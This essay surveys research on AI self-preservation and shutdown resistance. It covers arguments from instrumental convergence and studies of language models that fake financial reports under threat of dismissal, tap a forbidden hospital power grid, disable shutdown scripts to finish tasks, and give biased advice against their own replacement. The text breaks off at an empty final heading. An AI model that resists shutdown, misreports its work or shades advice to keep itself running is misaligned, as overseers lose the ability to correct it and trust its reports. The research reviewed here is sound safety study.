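Suppose the operators of an AI agent tell it that they will replace it unless it scores at least 10 points. It can take a certain 8 points or an equal chance of 0 or 16. If it wants to keep running, it is in the same position as the hungry animal and should gamble.

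This arithmetic applies to anything that maximizes its chance of reaching a threshold, even though the evidence from animals is mixed. An animal has to work out its needs and its odds from experience, whereas the agent can read its threshold in its instructions, which makes it more like a player in the laboratory games than a junco. But the animal studies are a reason not to assume that real agents will choose the option with the best chance of reaching the threshold.

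With these payoffs, the operators lose nothing on average if the agent gambles. If the gamble instead either earns 12 or loses 100, the agent still has an even chance of avoiding replacement, but the operators lose 44 on average. Replacement is the worst thing that can happen to the agent, however much damage it causes.

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, show that an agent can behave like this without caring about survival at all. Their agent has a budget of b, which rises and falls with its rewards, and it has to stop when the budget reaches zero. It can therefore never lose more than b, so in place of a reward R it effectively receives

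max(−b, R)

In one example, an assistant can give a moderate answer, with a 90% chance of +10 and a 10% chance of −20, or a very detailed one, with a 95% chance of +10 and a 5% chance of −100. The moderate answer is better for the user, with an expected value of 7 against 4.5. But if the assistant has a budget of 10 and one round left, it can lose at most 10 with either answer. The moderate answer is then worth 8 to the assistant and the detailed one 9, so it picks the detailed one. If many rounds remain, the assistant also has future rewards to protect, which makes it more cautious and can even make it too cautious for the user's good.

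In *Survive at All Costs*, the closest test with language models, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models manage a company's financial reports for five years and told them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. Each model did the job five times, for a total of 20 runs. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. None of the models faked a report in the profitable years. They faked 7 of the 20 reports in the first year of losses, 10 in the second and 14 in the third, and in many of these cases they also overwrote the original data.

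The models faced the threat of dismissal in the profitable years too, so the increase may not reflect growing desperation. But now they also had bad news to report, and they might have hidden it even without the threat.

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, varied how scarce power was. They gave groups of four agents the goal of surviving 13 turns, each of which used one unit of power. The agents could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units from a forbidden grid, and the prompt included a warning that this grid supplied hospitals and homes. Nearly half of the 11 models used the grid substantially more when power was scarce, even though equal shares of the battery would have kept all four agents alive. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used it. Some other models used it even when they had enough power to last the whole game, so desperation can't explain their choice.

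Several studies suggest that a demanding goal can be enough to cause such behavior, even when nothing threatens the agent. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave agents tasks that they could not complete within the rules, such as meeting a deadline that required a flight when the rules forbade flying. The agents should have refused, but they tended to break the rules and justify it as necessary to help the user. Li (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tied tasks to a performance indicator. Some models broke ethical or legal constraints to meet it and, when asked later, judged their own conduct unethical.

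In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models gamble. The models could stop playing or choose among three bets, all of which lost money on average. Models asked to set their own profit target went bankrupt in about 36% of games, compared with 19% otherwise. They also chose the most variable bet more often, although it had the same expected loss as the least variable one. An instruction to maximize reward had no such effect. The models with targets raised them during play in nearly half of the games, whereas an animal following the energy-budget rule would play safe once it had enough food.

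The evidence therefore supports the parallel with starving animals better for targets than for survival. Language models take more risks and break more rules when they are falling short of a target, but no experiment here shows that fear of replacement is the reason. Removing an agent's concern for itself would not solve this problem as long as it still had a target to hit. A rescue robot told that anything under ten survivors counts as failure might reject a plan certain to save eight people in favor of one with an even chance of saving sixteen or none. A designer can avoid this by making every additional survivor count equally. This is harder with self-directed caution, because an agent usually either survives or doesn't.

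## Whether a fear of death would become resistance to shutdown

When an agent gambles badly or fakes a report, people can usually limit the damage by switching it off. They lose that option if the agent resists. The argument that a fear of death would lead to resistance has four premises:

1. The designers train the agent to avoid its own end.
2. The agent treats shutdown as relevantly like that end.
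3. The agent can affect whether shutdown happens.
4. Nothing stronger outweighs the aversion.

An agent that meets all four conditions will try to stay on. The agents in the mouse arena, which had no off switch, met at most the first condition.

### Finishing the job and staying alive

An agent may also resist shutdown without any fear of death. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If somebody turns it off, it plays no more chess, which is a very bad outcome by its own standards. He predicts that a powerful enough chess robot would try to stop people from unplugging it and would copy itself onto other machines.

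Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this into a thesis called *instrumental convergence*. A few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping one's present goals, help with almost any final goal, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. An agent whose goal lies in the future has a reason to keep operating so that it can work on that goal, even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival. This *instrumental self-preservation* lasts only as long as staying in operation helps with something else.

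Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom dislikes the word. He points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. A survival drive in the strict sense is more like hunger. People often confuse having a reason to survive with having a drive to survive. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said of chatbots that "They want to survive like we do". When asked whether one of them really had a survival instinct, he made a different claim, about subgoals.

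The difference shows up in a simple calculation. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each remaining step of its task, and blocking shutdown costs it 2. With n steps left, a purely task-driven agent gains n by staying on, so it resists only if more than two steps remain. Now add a penalty of 200 for dying, and let d be the degree to which the agent treats shutdown as death, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The agent resists when

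n + 200d > 2

With no work left, n is 0 and the agent still resists if d is above 1%.

This arithmetic only illustrates incentives, and a trained network may never do any such calculation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions a related warning from Alex Turner, who proved some of the best-known theorems about power-seeking in AI. Turner argues that trained agents do not generally aim at the reward used to train them. An agent that lost 200 points whenever it died in training may have learned habits that kept it alive without learning to care about death.

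Still, the calculation shows why some remedies work for one motive and fail for the other. One is to make the agent short-sighted. If each later step counts for half as much as the one before, the remaining work is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2. The task-driven agent then never resists, however long its job. When its work is done, the fearful agent still resists exactly as before, because it would incur the penalty for shutdown immediately.

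Removing the fear of death is not enough to prevent resistance either. *Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes an agent that places no value on its own continuation, and argues that such an agent has no basis for blackmail, deception or resistance. But the task-driven agent also places no value on its continuation, and it still resists shutdown when it has three steps left. The proposal therefore also needs its second part, a constraint that keeps the agent from considering its own existence when it plans.

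The two motives also lead to different responses to correction. Bostrom thinks that keeping its goals matters even more to an agent than survival, since a copy with the same goals could carry on the work. The chess robot would therefore resist retraining as a checkers robot. An agent that feared only its own end might accept a new task as long as it kept running. But it would have a reason to resist having the fear removed, because without it the agent would no longer protect itself.

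### Fetching the coffee

A designer who copies animal fear deliberately makes the first premise true. Researchers have argued for years over whether anything similar would appear in an agent whose designers didn't copy that fear.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think a fear of death would not become resistance to shutdown in AI systems. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they argue that animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, whereas AI systems did not evolve this way. They also argue that intelligence by itself supplies no goals and doesn't produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". Their example is orangutans, which are clever and mostly solitary, and whose females do not seek dominance.

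The article set off an online argument, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best policy for fetching coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human would switch the robot off. Russell stressed that the robot had no built-in survival instinct.

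LeCun replied that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so people can turn it off then. He also thought that only very foolish designers would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. Russell answered that companies do pursue badly chosen objectives. He took LeCun's own remark that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks as proof that the objective had been wrong.

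In much of this debate, the two sides are talking about different things. Zador and LeCun deny that a machine will have a survival drive, while Russell asserts that it will preserve itself as a means to its goals, and they can both be right. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Turner complains that nobody in the debate asked how probable it is, given a particular environment and some idea of what the agent's objective might be, that seeking power is the best policy or that the agent learns to seek it. He considers this the useful question.

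LeCun's replies are much weaker when applied to an agent that fears death, because its fear doesn't end once it has fetched the coffee. In the same debate, he also argued that subgoals influence behavior much less than hardwired objectives do. If he is right, that is a reason not to copy animal fear, because copying it would turn survival from a subgoal into a hardwired objective.

### How much the convergence argument proves

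In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) raises two objections to the argument from instrumental convergence. The first is that an agent can have many goals, and staying on may help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Even if survival helps with fetching coffee, an agent with ten goals, including that one, won't necessarily try to survive. Anyone who argues that it will has to specify the other goals and how much each one counts.

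Thorstad's second objection concerns the step from resistance to human extinction. For that step, agents must resist even when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe, and such a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have. A coffee robot has no customers if everyone is dead. (A robot that values only the existence of coffee wouldn't mind.)

Both objections seem right as criticisms of the general argument, but they are less reassuring for a designer who wants to add a fear of death. The first is that the argument needs an assumption about what the agent's goals are and how heavily each counts, and a penalty of 200 for dying supplies part of that assumption. The second doesn't address ordinary harm. For example, a warehouse robot that keeps driving after an operator tells it to stop can break somebody's leg without ruining any of its own goals.

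Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly supports the broader claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power. Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing them at random, then asks which options most of those goals would favor. Under several definitions of power, having more of it is useful. But many pairs of options can't be ranked by power unless we already know something about the agent's goals, and in those cases the theory yields no prediction. The theory is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

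An agent may be unable to rank shutdown against staying on if shutdown makes possible something that staying on does not. For instance, an agent that wants a hospital to run well may do best by letting a better system replace it. If the agent also fears being replaced, it has a reason to underrate the better system.

### Breeding and natural selection

A survival drive could also arise through competition. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection acts on anything that competes and varies, including AI systems. Companies and armed forces will keep and copy the most successful systems. Hendrycks expects these to be selfish, because selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others.

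*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" broadly enough to include an AI that automates a job and leaves many people out of work, even if the AI has no idea what a human is. A spreadsheet program that spread because it replaced bookkeepers would presumably qualify. So selection for this kind of selfishness does not have to produce anything that minds being turned off.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the difference. But they think Hendrycks draws too much from this. In typical natural selection, small random changes pass from parents to offspring, and nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, borrow ideas from competitors and decide which systems to copy. Boudry and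 Friederich compare this to domesticating animals, where breeders can select for docility.

They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision would resist reprogramming and being switched off. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry reports that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does.

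The comparison with domestication is only partly reassuring. A sheep lets people handle it but still runs from a wolf, so breeding for docility did not remove its fear of death. Sheep inherited that fear from wild ancestors, whereas an AI system starts without one, which supports Boudry and Friederich. But selection can also produce traits that nobody intended. Customers want agents that finish long jobs despite setbacks, and Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, observes that an overly persistent agent may treat a shutdown order as another obstacle to get around. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn that some operators may even release self-preserving systems deliberately, because they underestimate the danger or expect to profit.

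The case that a supervised AI system will develop a survival drive by itself is weak, though there is a fairly strong case that it will show some self-preservation as a means to other goals. Neither conclusion makes it safer to build the drive in. If Zador, LeCun, Boudry and Friederich are right that machines lack a survival instinct because they never had to evolve one, a designer who copies the instinct from mice gives up that advantage.

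### When shutdown counts as death

The second premise is not obvious, because an agent that learned to avoid a robot predator may have learned to avoid that particular robot, anything that approaches quickly, or whatever ends the run. Only the last of these clearly covers an off switch.

Shutdown also differs from an animal's death in that people can often reverse it. Bostrom notes that a software agent can copy itself or move to another body, so keeping any particular copy running may matter little to it. Fisher, in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, asks why an AI would fear being turned off if it were confident of being turned on again. It might instead fear not having a proper backup.

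This would lower d, the degree to which shutdown counts as death, but d has to be very low before the agent stops resisting. Suppose the agent regards permanent deletion as death and sees no loss in a shutdown followed by a restart. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that nobody will restart it, its expected loss from shutdown is 0.05 × 200 = 10, five times its loss from blocking. People who retire a system for good could not honestly tell it that it has even a 95% chance of being restarted.

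Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give a formal reason to expect resistance in situations that training never covered. Many different goals can produce the same behavior in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent whose goal is the coin and an agent whose goal is the end of the level behave identically until somebody moves the coin. Krakovna and Kramar consider all the goals that fit an agent's behavior in training, and assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them.

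They then put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. The shutdown state gives its reward once, while carrying on leads to other states that the agent can visit repeatedly. In the simplest case, there is only one such state. If all the visits to it are together worth 1.5 times a single visit after discounting, and the reward is 5 for shutdown and 3 for each visit, then shutting down has the higher total, 5 to 4.5. If the two rewards are swapped, carrying on has the higher total, 7.5 to 3.

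Neither state appeared in training, so the swapped goal fits the training data just as well as the original and is equally likely. With n states that the agent can revisit, each goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that favor carrying on. The agent therefore avoids shutdown under at least

n / (n + 1)

of the possible goals. For nine such states, that is 90%.

Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions that the proof requires. The agent must learn a goal and give enough weight to the future, and no state it can reach from the new situation can be similar enough to a training state to count as the same one. Rewards also can't be negative, which excludes agents like the one that Sanchez and colleagues accidentally taught to seek death, which could escape constant penalties by ending the run.

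Thorstad disputes the assumption that all the goals are equally likely. He gives the example of finding somebody's pet albino snake unattended. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. Though the situation is new to you, you will almost certainly walk away, and adding more bad options hardly changes that. On Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, an agent would have at most an even chance of walking away, and each further option would lower the probability. Real AI systems carry over what they have learned about theft and snakes, so one that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honor shutdown requests may honor one in a new setting.

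This is a convincing reply to the theorem, at least as a description of current AI systems. But if Thorstad is right that lessons from training carry over to new situations, an agent trained to fear death, which has learned to avoid predators, cliffs and flat batteries, could well avoid an off switch too. If Krakovna and Kramar's assumption were true, the fear would not carry over, because training would not constrain how the agent values any new kind of shutdown. The agent would probably still resist, but no more than one without the fear.

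Whether an agent trained to avoid death also resists shutdown depends on its training examples. If it dies in a thousand different ways in training and loses 200 points each time, it is likely to treat shutdown as another death. If its training also includes thousands of ordinary shutdowns with no penalty, it can learn to tell shutdown from death. Thorstad agrees that current training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more could make agents safer. Such training would have to cover permanent shutdown as well as overnight pauses, because an agent could otherwise learn that only the pauses are harmless.

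### Reaching the switch

The third premise depends partly on how the system is built. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry points out that no chess engine resists being switched off just before checkmate, even though it can't win if somebody unplugs it. This is weak evidence about motives, because the engine can only choose chess moves, and none of them affects the power supply. It would behave the same way if its programmers had somehow given it a fear of death.

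Omohundro's chess robot is different because it can act in the world and foresee the consequences. Bostrom adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice its instrumental reasons. Many language-model agents can already run commands on the computers that host them, and in some tests they have kept working after being told to shut down.

Access is seldom all or nothing. Russell's coffee robot presses its button however small the risk of interference, because pressing it carries no penalty. If the coffee is worth 1 and pressing the button carries a penalty of 0.01, the robot presses it only when the chance of being switched off is above 1%. Zador's main objection in the debate was in effect that the penalty is high, because attacking people would be dangerous for the robot. They might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. Russell found armed protector robots frightening,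 and pointed out that Zador's other suggestion, a force field around the off switch, was the kind of thing he wanted to prevent.

Making resistance less likely to succeed has the same effect as raising its penalty. If an attempt to block shutdown still carries a penalty of 2 but works only one time in ten, the task-driven agent resists only with more than 20 steps left. The fearful agent with no work left resists only if it treats shutdown as death to a degree above 10%, instead of 1%. A lock on the switch that stops most task-driven agents would therefore still be far too weak to stop an agent that fully regards shutdown as death.

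It is also hard to block every way an agent could resist shutdown. Designers can place the switch beyond the agent's reach, so that cutting the power doesn't require its cooperation. But an agent that reports to its operators can still influence their decision, for example by leaving out a mistake that would have made them turn it off. Designers can't prevent this by cutting off communication, because useful agents have to talk to people.

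### Ranking survival below obedience

A designer could accept the first three premises and try to make the fourth false by giving the agent something it values more than survival.

Asking the agent to stop may help. Thorstad compares an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but whose preference changes when it is told to drop it. For an AI system, a request is also evidence, because people who urgently want to stop a machine probably have a reason. Suppose a shutdown request persuades an agent that carrying on has a 1% chance of causing harm worth 10,000, which is an expected harm of 100. A task-driven agent with ten steps left would gain only 10 − 2 = 8 by blocking shutdown, so it complies. If the agent also loses 200 by dying, it would gain 208 by blocking shutdown, which exceeds the expected harm, so it carries on.

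In his essay for Human Progress, Boudry suggests a blunter method: tell an AI never to resist shutdown, and set its reward to zero if it does. This would work for an agent that can only earn positive rewards, because zero is then the worst result. But an agent that receives −200 for dying would still do better by resisting and getting zero. The penalty for resisting has to be larger than the penalty for dying, and the agent has to expect that somebody will notice its resistance. Boudry would not build an agent with a penalty for death. He thinks an AI should be indifferent to being shut down by authorized people.

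The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov proposed the best-known ranking. His First Law forbids robots to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. The Second Law requires robots to obey orders unless this conflicts with the First, and the Third requires them to protect their own existence unless this conflicts with the first two. A robot told to switch itself off should therefore do so, unless somebody would be hurt as a result.

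In Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), this goes wrong. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool near a danger that could destroy him. Speedy was expensive, so his makers gave him an unusually strong Third Law, and the engineer who sent him gave the order casually. At a certain distance from the pool, his drive to obey and his drive to avoid the danger are equally strong, so he runs around the pool in circles. One of the engineers breaks the deadlock by putting his own life in danger, which triggers the First Law.

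In the story, the laws work as weights rather than as a strict ranking. Suppose obeying the order is worth 50 and being destroyed is worth -200, and the chance of destruction rises from zero far away to 50% at the pool. A robot that weighs the order against the danger only at its current position will stall where the chance reaches 25%, because 0.25 × 200 = 50. A robot that plans ahead would compare whole trips and never set out, because the expected loss at the pool is 100, which outweighs the 50 for obeying. Planning would therefore stop the circling, but the robot would still disobey. The same weights would also make it ignore an order to shut down permanently.

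Under a strict ranking of the Laws, Speedy would have walked to the pool and perhaps been destroyed carrying out a casual order. His makers strengthened the Third Law to prevent this kind of waste. Anyone who builds valuable robots would be tempted to do the same.

In theory, a strict ranking solves the problem of shutdown, because no amount of fear can then outweigh a valid order. But the fear is still there if the higher rule fails. Fisher worries that errors in software or reasoning could disable the first two laws, or that an AI could decide they were against its interests and look for a way to disable them. The ranking could also fail less dramatically. The robot can't obey every stranger who shouts "switch off", so it has to judge whether the person is authorized and means it. An agent with a strong aversion to shutdown could learn to doubt such orders, while an agent with no such aversion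 and no work left would gain nothing by doubting them.

Fisher nevertheless makes a case for building in some self-preservation. A robot without any would bump into things, overheat, fail to go for repairs and be easy for malicious people to damage, all of which wastes money and knowledge. Fisher wants to replace Asimov's laws with a total cost for each possible action:

κ₁φ₁ + κ₂φ₂ + κ₃φ₃

Here φ₁ is the harm to the health of the people affected, φ₂ is the harm to their well-being, including their property, and φ₃ is the harm to the AI's own mind. The constants κ set how much each counts. Fisher treats the robot's body as worth much less than its mind. The AI should avoid actions that raise the total. (As printed, the rule tells it to avoid lowering the total cost, which must be a slip.)

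The formula could protect people's lives well if the constants are chosen sensibly, but it does not protect their ability to switch the AI off. It has no term for obedience because Fisher deliberately drops Asimov's Second Law as unfair to AIs. Suppose permanent shutdown would do 200 units of harm to the AI's mind, while refusing would do 50 units of harm to its owners in lost money and inconvenience. Refusing does less total harm, so the formula favors it. Fisher also allows that an AI might resist out of a sense of what is right, without being afraid.

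Fisher also suggests giving AIs a stronger sense that they are temporary. An agent that expects to end eventually has less reason to take extreme measures to avoid ending now. This works if the agent counts later losses as heavily as present ones, because it gains nothing by postponing a death that is bound to come. But most reinforcement-learning agents discount the future. With a factor of 0.995 per step, as in the mouse experiment, postponing a loss of 200 by three steps reduces the discounted loss by about 3. This outweighs the penalty of 2 for blocking the shutdown, so the agent would keep blocking it every three steps.

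Most of the benefits on Fisher's list come from avoiding damage, which a designer can separate from avoiding shutdown. The designer could set a robot's penalty for a broken arm at the price of the repair, and its penalty for being switched off at zero. The robot would still steer around holes and return to its charger, but its only reason to interfere with an operator switching it off would be unfinished work.

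## Self-preservation in current language models

Developers train language models to predict text, most of it written by people, and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. They do not give the models a penalty for dying. If these models protect themselves, the tendency must have another source, and a designer who added an animal's fear of death would be strengthening a tendency that already exists.

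A model might resist shutdown for several reasons, and each should lead to different behavior. A model with a survival drive should resist even when it has no work left, and more strongly when the shutdown is permanent. A model whose only goal is to finish its task should stop resisting once the task is done or somebody cancels it. If a model is imitating stories about AI, its behavior should depend on how much the situation resembles one. A model that detects signs of a test may do whatever the testers seem to be looking for.

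### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model had a simple task in an environment that contained a shutdown mechanism. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the mechanism to finish the task. The rate of interference varied widely between models and reached 97%, even though the instructions explicitly told the model not to interfere.

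The strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown also affected how often models obeyed it. They obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is odd because developers generally intend the system prompt to take priority.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda looked for the cause by changing the instructions in a similar test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request math problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. With the third problem came a warning that the next request would shut the machine down. If the model obeyed and made the request, it could not submit its answers. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times:

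| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with any shutdown warning | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% overstates how much the model resisted, because the researchers counted everything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to submit the answers early or save them. But in some runs with an advance instruction, the model did try to disable the shutdown script.

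The last two rows are the best evidence against a survival drive. The threat of a wipe should have made a model with such a drive resist more, and a model that has finished its work has no other obvious reason to resist. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. (With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%.)

These results are consistent with a mild preference for staying on that a clear instruction can override. They also depend on the instruction's exact wording. Schlatter's team had tried clearer instructions too, but these did not eliminate the resistance. The Google DeepMind researchers tested those instructions in their own setup and found them less effective than their own.

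### One task or a general motive

In the comments on the post, one of the researchers distinguished two possible explanations for the results. The model might be protecting its current task, which shutdown would prevent it from finishing, or training might have given it a general tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The researcher thought the first explanation was sufficient but did not rule out the second.

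Another commenter replied that resisting shutdown to complete a task is already the problem. Staying on helps with almost any task, so a model without any lasting motive could work this out each time and always resist shutdown. On this view, the model's response to the clearer instruction showed only that following instructions outweighed its reasons for staying on.

Both points seem right, but the distinction affects how to fix the problem. If the model is only protecting a task, people can change the task or say what takes priority. A general motive to preserve itself would remain after either change. Training a language model to fear death would give it that general motive, and the instruction that worked every time for Gemini might then fail.

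### Stopping ordinary work

Newer models mostly stop when an operator they can identify tells them to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop at different points in records of coding work and asked seven models to respond. The requests ranged from a plain "stop" to a warning that the job had used 95% of its budget. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from their operator.

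The researchers ran 63,000 tests, using two sets of benchmark tasks (SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2) and a collection of real developers' sessions (SWE-chat). They counted a model as non-compliant if it refused, postponed the shutdown or simply carried on working:

| Non-compliance | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
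| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Without the signature check, non-compliance was usually higher. On Terminal-Bench 2 it rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from zero to 23% for Fable 5. Ignoring an unsigned message can be sensible, since anybody might have written it and a model that obeys every request to stop is easy to sabotage. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files the models had to read, Gemini stopped working in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in only one.

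Doubts about authority can't explain all the refusals. In the real developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation. These post-confirmation cases were a little under 1% of all responses in those sessions.

The reasons models gave mostly concerned the task or the request. Some models put the task first, some said they had nearly finished, and others found the request suspicious. Kimi took a warning about the budget as a reason to hurry and apply its fix. A wish to keep existing was not among the common reasons, but many responses gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real one.

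Models were least likely to resist when the message said that somebody had cancelled the task. In the developers' sessions, non-compliance was 0.3% after a cancellation and 2.7% after a plain request to stop. This also suggests that the models were not trying to stay on for its own sake. If they had been, cancelling the task should have made little difference.

On SWE-bench Verified, non-compliance also rose from 0.3% near the start of the work to 1.2% near the end. This makes sense if the reward comes only on completion, since a nearly finished job is the worst one to abandon. If every step earned the same reward, non-compliance should fall instead, because an agent would lose most by stopping early. The other two sets of tests showed no such rise, so the pattern may be specific to one kind of task.

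### Judging one's own replacement

A model can also protect itself by giving biased advice. Suppose a company asks its AI system whether to replace it with one that scores 1.5 points higher on average. Switching takes effort and could go wrong, so either answer might be reasonable. But the answer should not depend on which of the two systems the company asks.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether to keep or replace an AI system in 1,000 invented scenarios. In each scenario, each model answered once as the incumbent (the system in use) and once as the candidate to replace it, with the same test scores. The candidate's average score was always higher, by up to 5 percentage points. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the incumbent when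 answering as the incumbent, but switching when answering as the candidate.

The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and 13 of the 23 models were above 40%. A model answering at random would get 25%, so a moderate rate means little by itself. But a random model would also recommend against itself in both roles 25% of the time, and Migliarini and colleagues report that this was extremely rare.

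The gap between the roles was widest when the candidate was only slightly better. As incumbents, the biased models warned about "switching costs", "integration risk" and the loss of a proven system. As candidates, they dismissed the same concerns and presented the small improvement as important.

When the model argues as the incumbent, the loss it is avoiding appears to be its own replacement, though it presents the loss as the company's. Its argument resembles ordinary caution, with the new system as the trigger and keeping the old one as the response. However, the model's concern about a bad switch depends on which side it is on, even though the switch would harm the company just as much when the model argues as the candidate.

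Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to compare the two systems as neutral outsiders. When the improvement was small, the neutral models often chose to keep the old system, so the risks of switching that the incumbents cited were at least partly real. As the improvement grew, the neutral models came to favor the candidate, while the most biased incumbents still opposed replacement.

Overall, the models agreed with the neutral judges more as candidates than as incumbents, and Migliarini and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from incumbents resisting replacement. This is less clear for small improvements. There, gpt-oss-20b's neutral judge, for instance, mostly favored the incumbent, so much of the inconsistency comes from the candidate favoring its own installation.

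Role-play could also explain the results. The model may argue for whichever system it represents, as a lawyer does for a client, without caring which one wins. The neutral control doesn't rule this out, because a neutral judge has no side to argue for. A further test could have the model speak for the company that sells one of the systems, rather than as the system. If the bias remained, it would be advocacy rather than self-preservation.

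### When keeping the old system harms users

In another version of the test, the incumbent was a known security risk that produced malicious code or vulnerable software more often than the candidate, which was otherwise equally capable. Compared with the original test, the self-preservation rate rose in three of the six models tested and fell in the other three. The average fell only from about 56% to 52%.

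Here, keeping the incumbent would harm its users. Models in the incumbent role still cited the risks of switching, even though keeping the incumbent was now more dangerous. So a model that constantly cites risks isn't necessarily being cautious for anyone else's sake.

A direct command to accept replacement reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1% in one Qwen3 model, and from 33.2% to 3.2% in a version of the same model that reasons at length before it answers. Describing the candidate as a fine-tuned version of the incumbent also reduced the bias in both.

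A low self-preservation rate is not always a good sign, because a model that recommends the candidate every time, whatever the evidence, gets the best possible score of 0%. In a further test, Migliarini and colleagues used the models' real names and benchmark results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest self-preservation rate, agreed at least half the time to be replaced by nearly every challenger. The challengers included GPT-5, which scored lower than Claude on a difficult science test (68.6% against 83.4%).

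Such a model is easy to replace, which its operators need when they have good reason to do so. But it gives bad advice on whether to replace it, since it might just as readily recommend a less safe system if somebody proposed one.

### Agents that can starve

Masumori and Ikegami sent models to fetch treasure on a grid based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents that gather resources. The researchers did not tell the models to survive, but their instructions listed killing another agent as a way to get energy.

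In one test, two agents started side by side with little energy and nothing to eat. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of runs and two Gemini models did so in 50%, while the Claude models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of runs. In another test, it refused in two thirds of runs to cross lethal poison to reach a treasure. A single drive to survive should also have led it to keep its energy in the first test.

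When the researchers added a sentence telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the attacks without this sentence may have reflected a genuine survival instinct. But nothing was at stake for the model in either version. The word "game" may simply have led the model to draw on a different kind of text, in which players treat each other less brutally. If there were again six runs per version, the attacks fell from five to one, and a difference of that size would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

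### Threats of replacement

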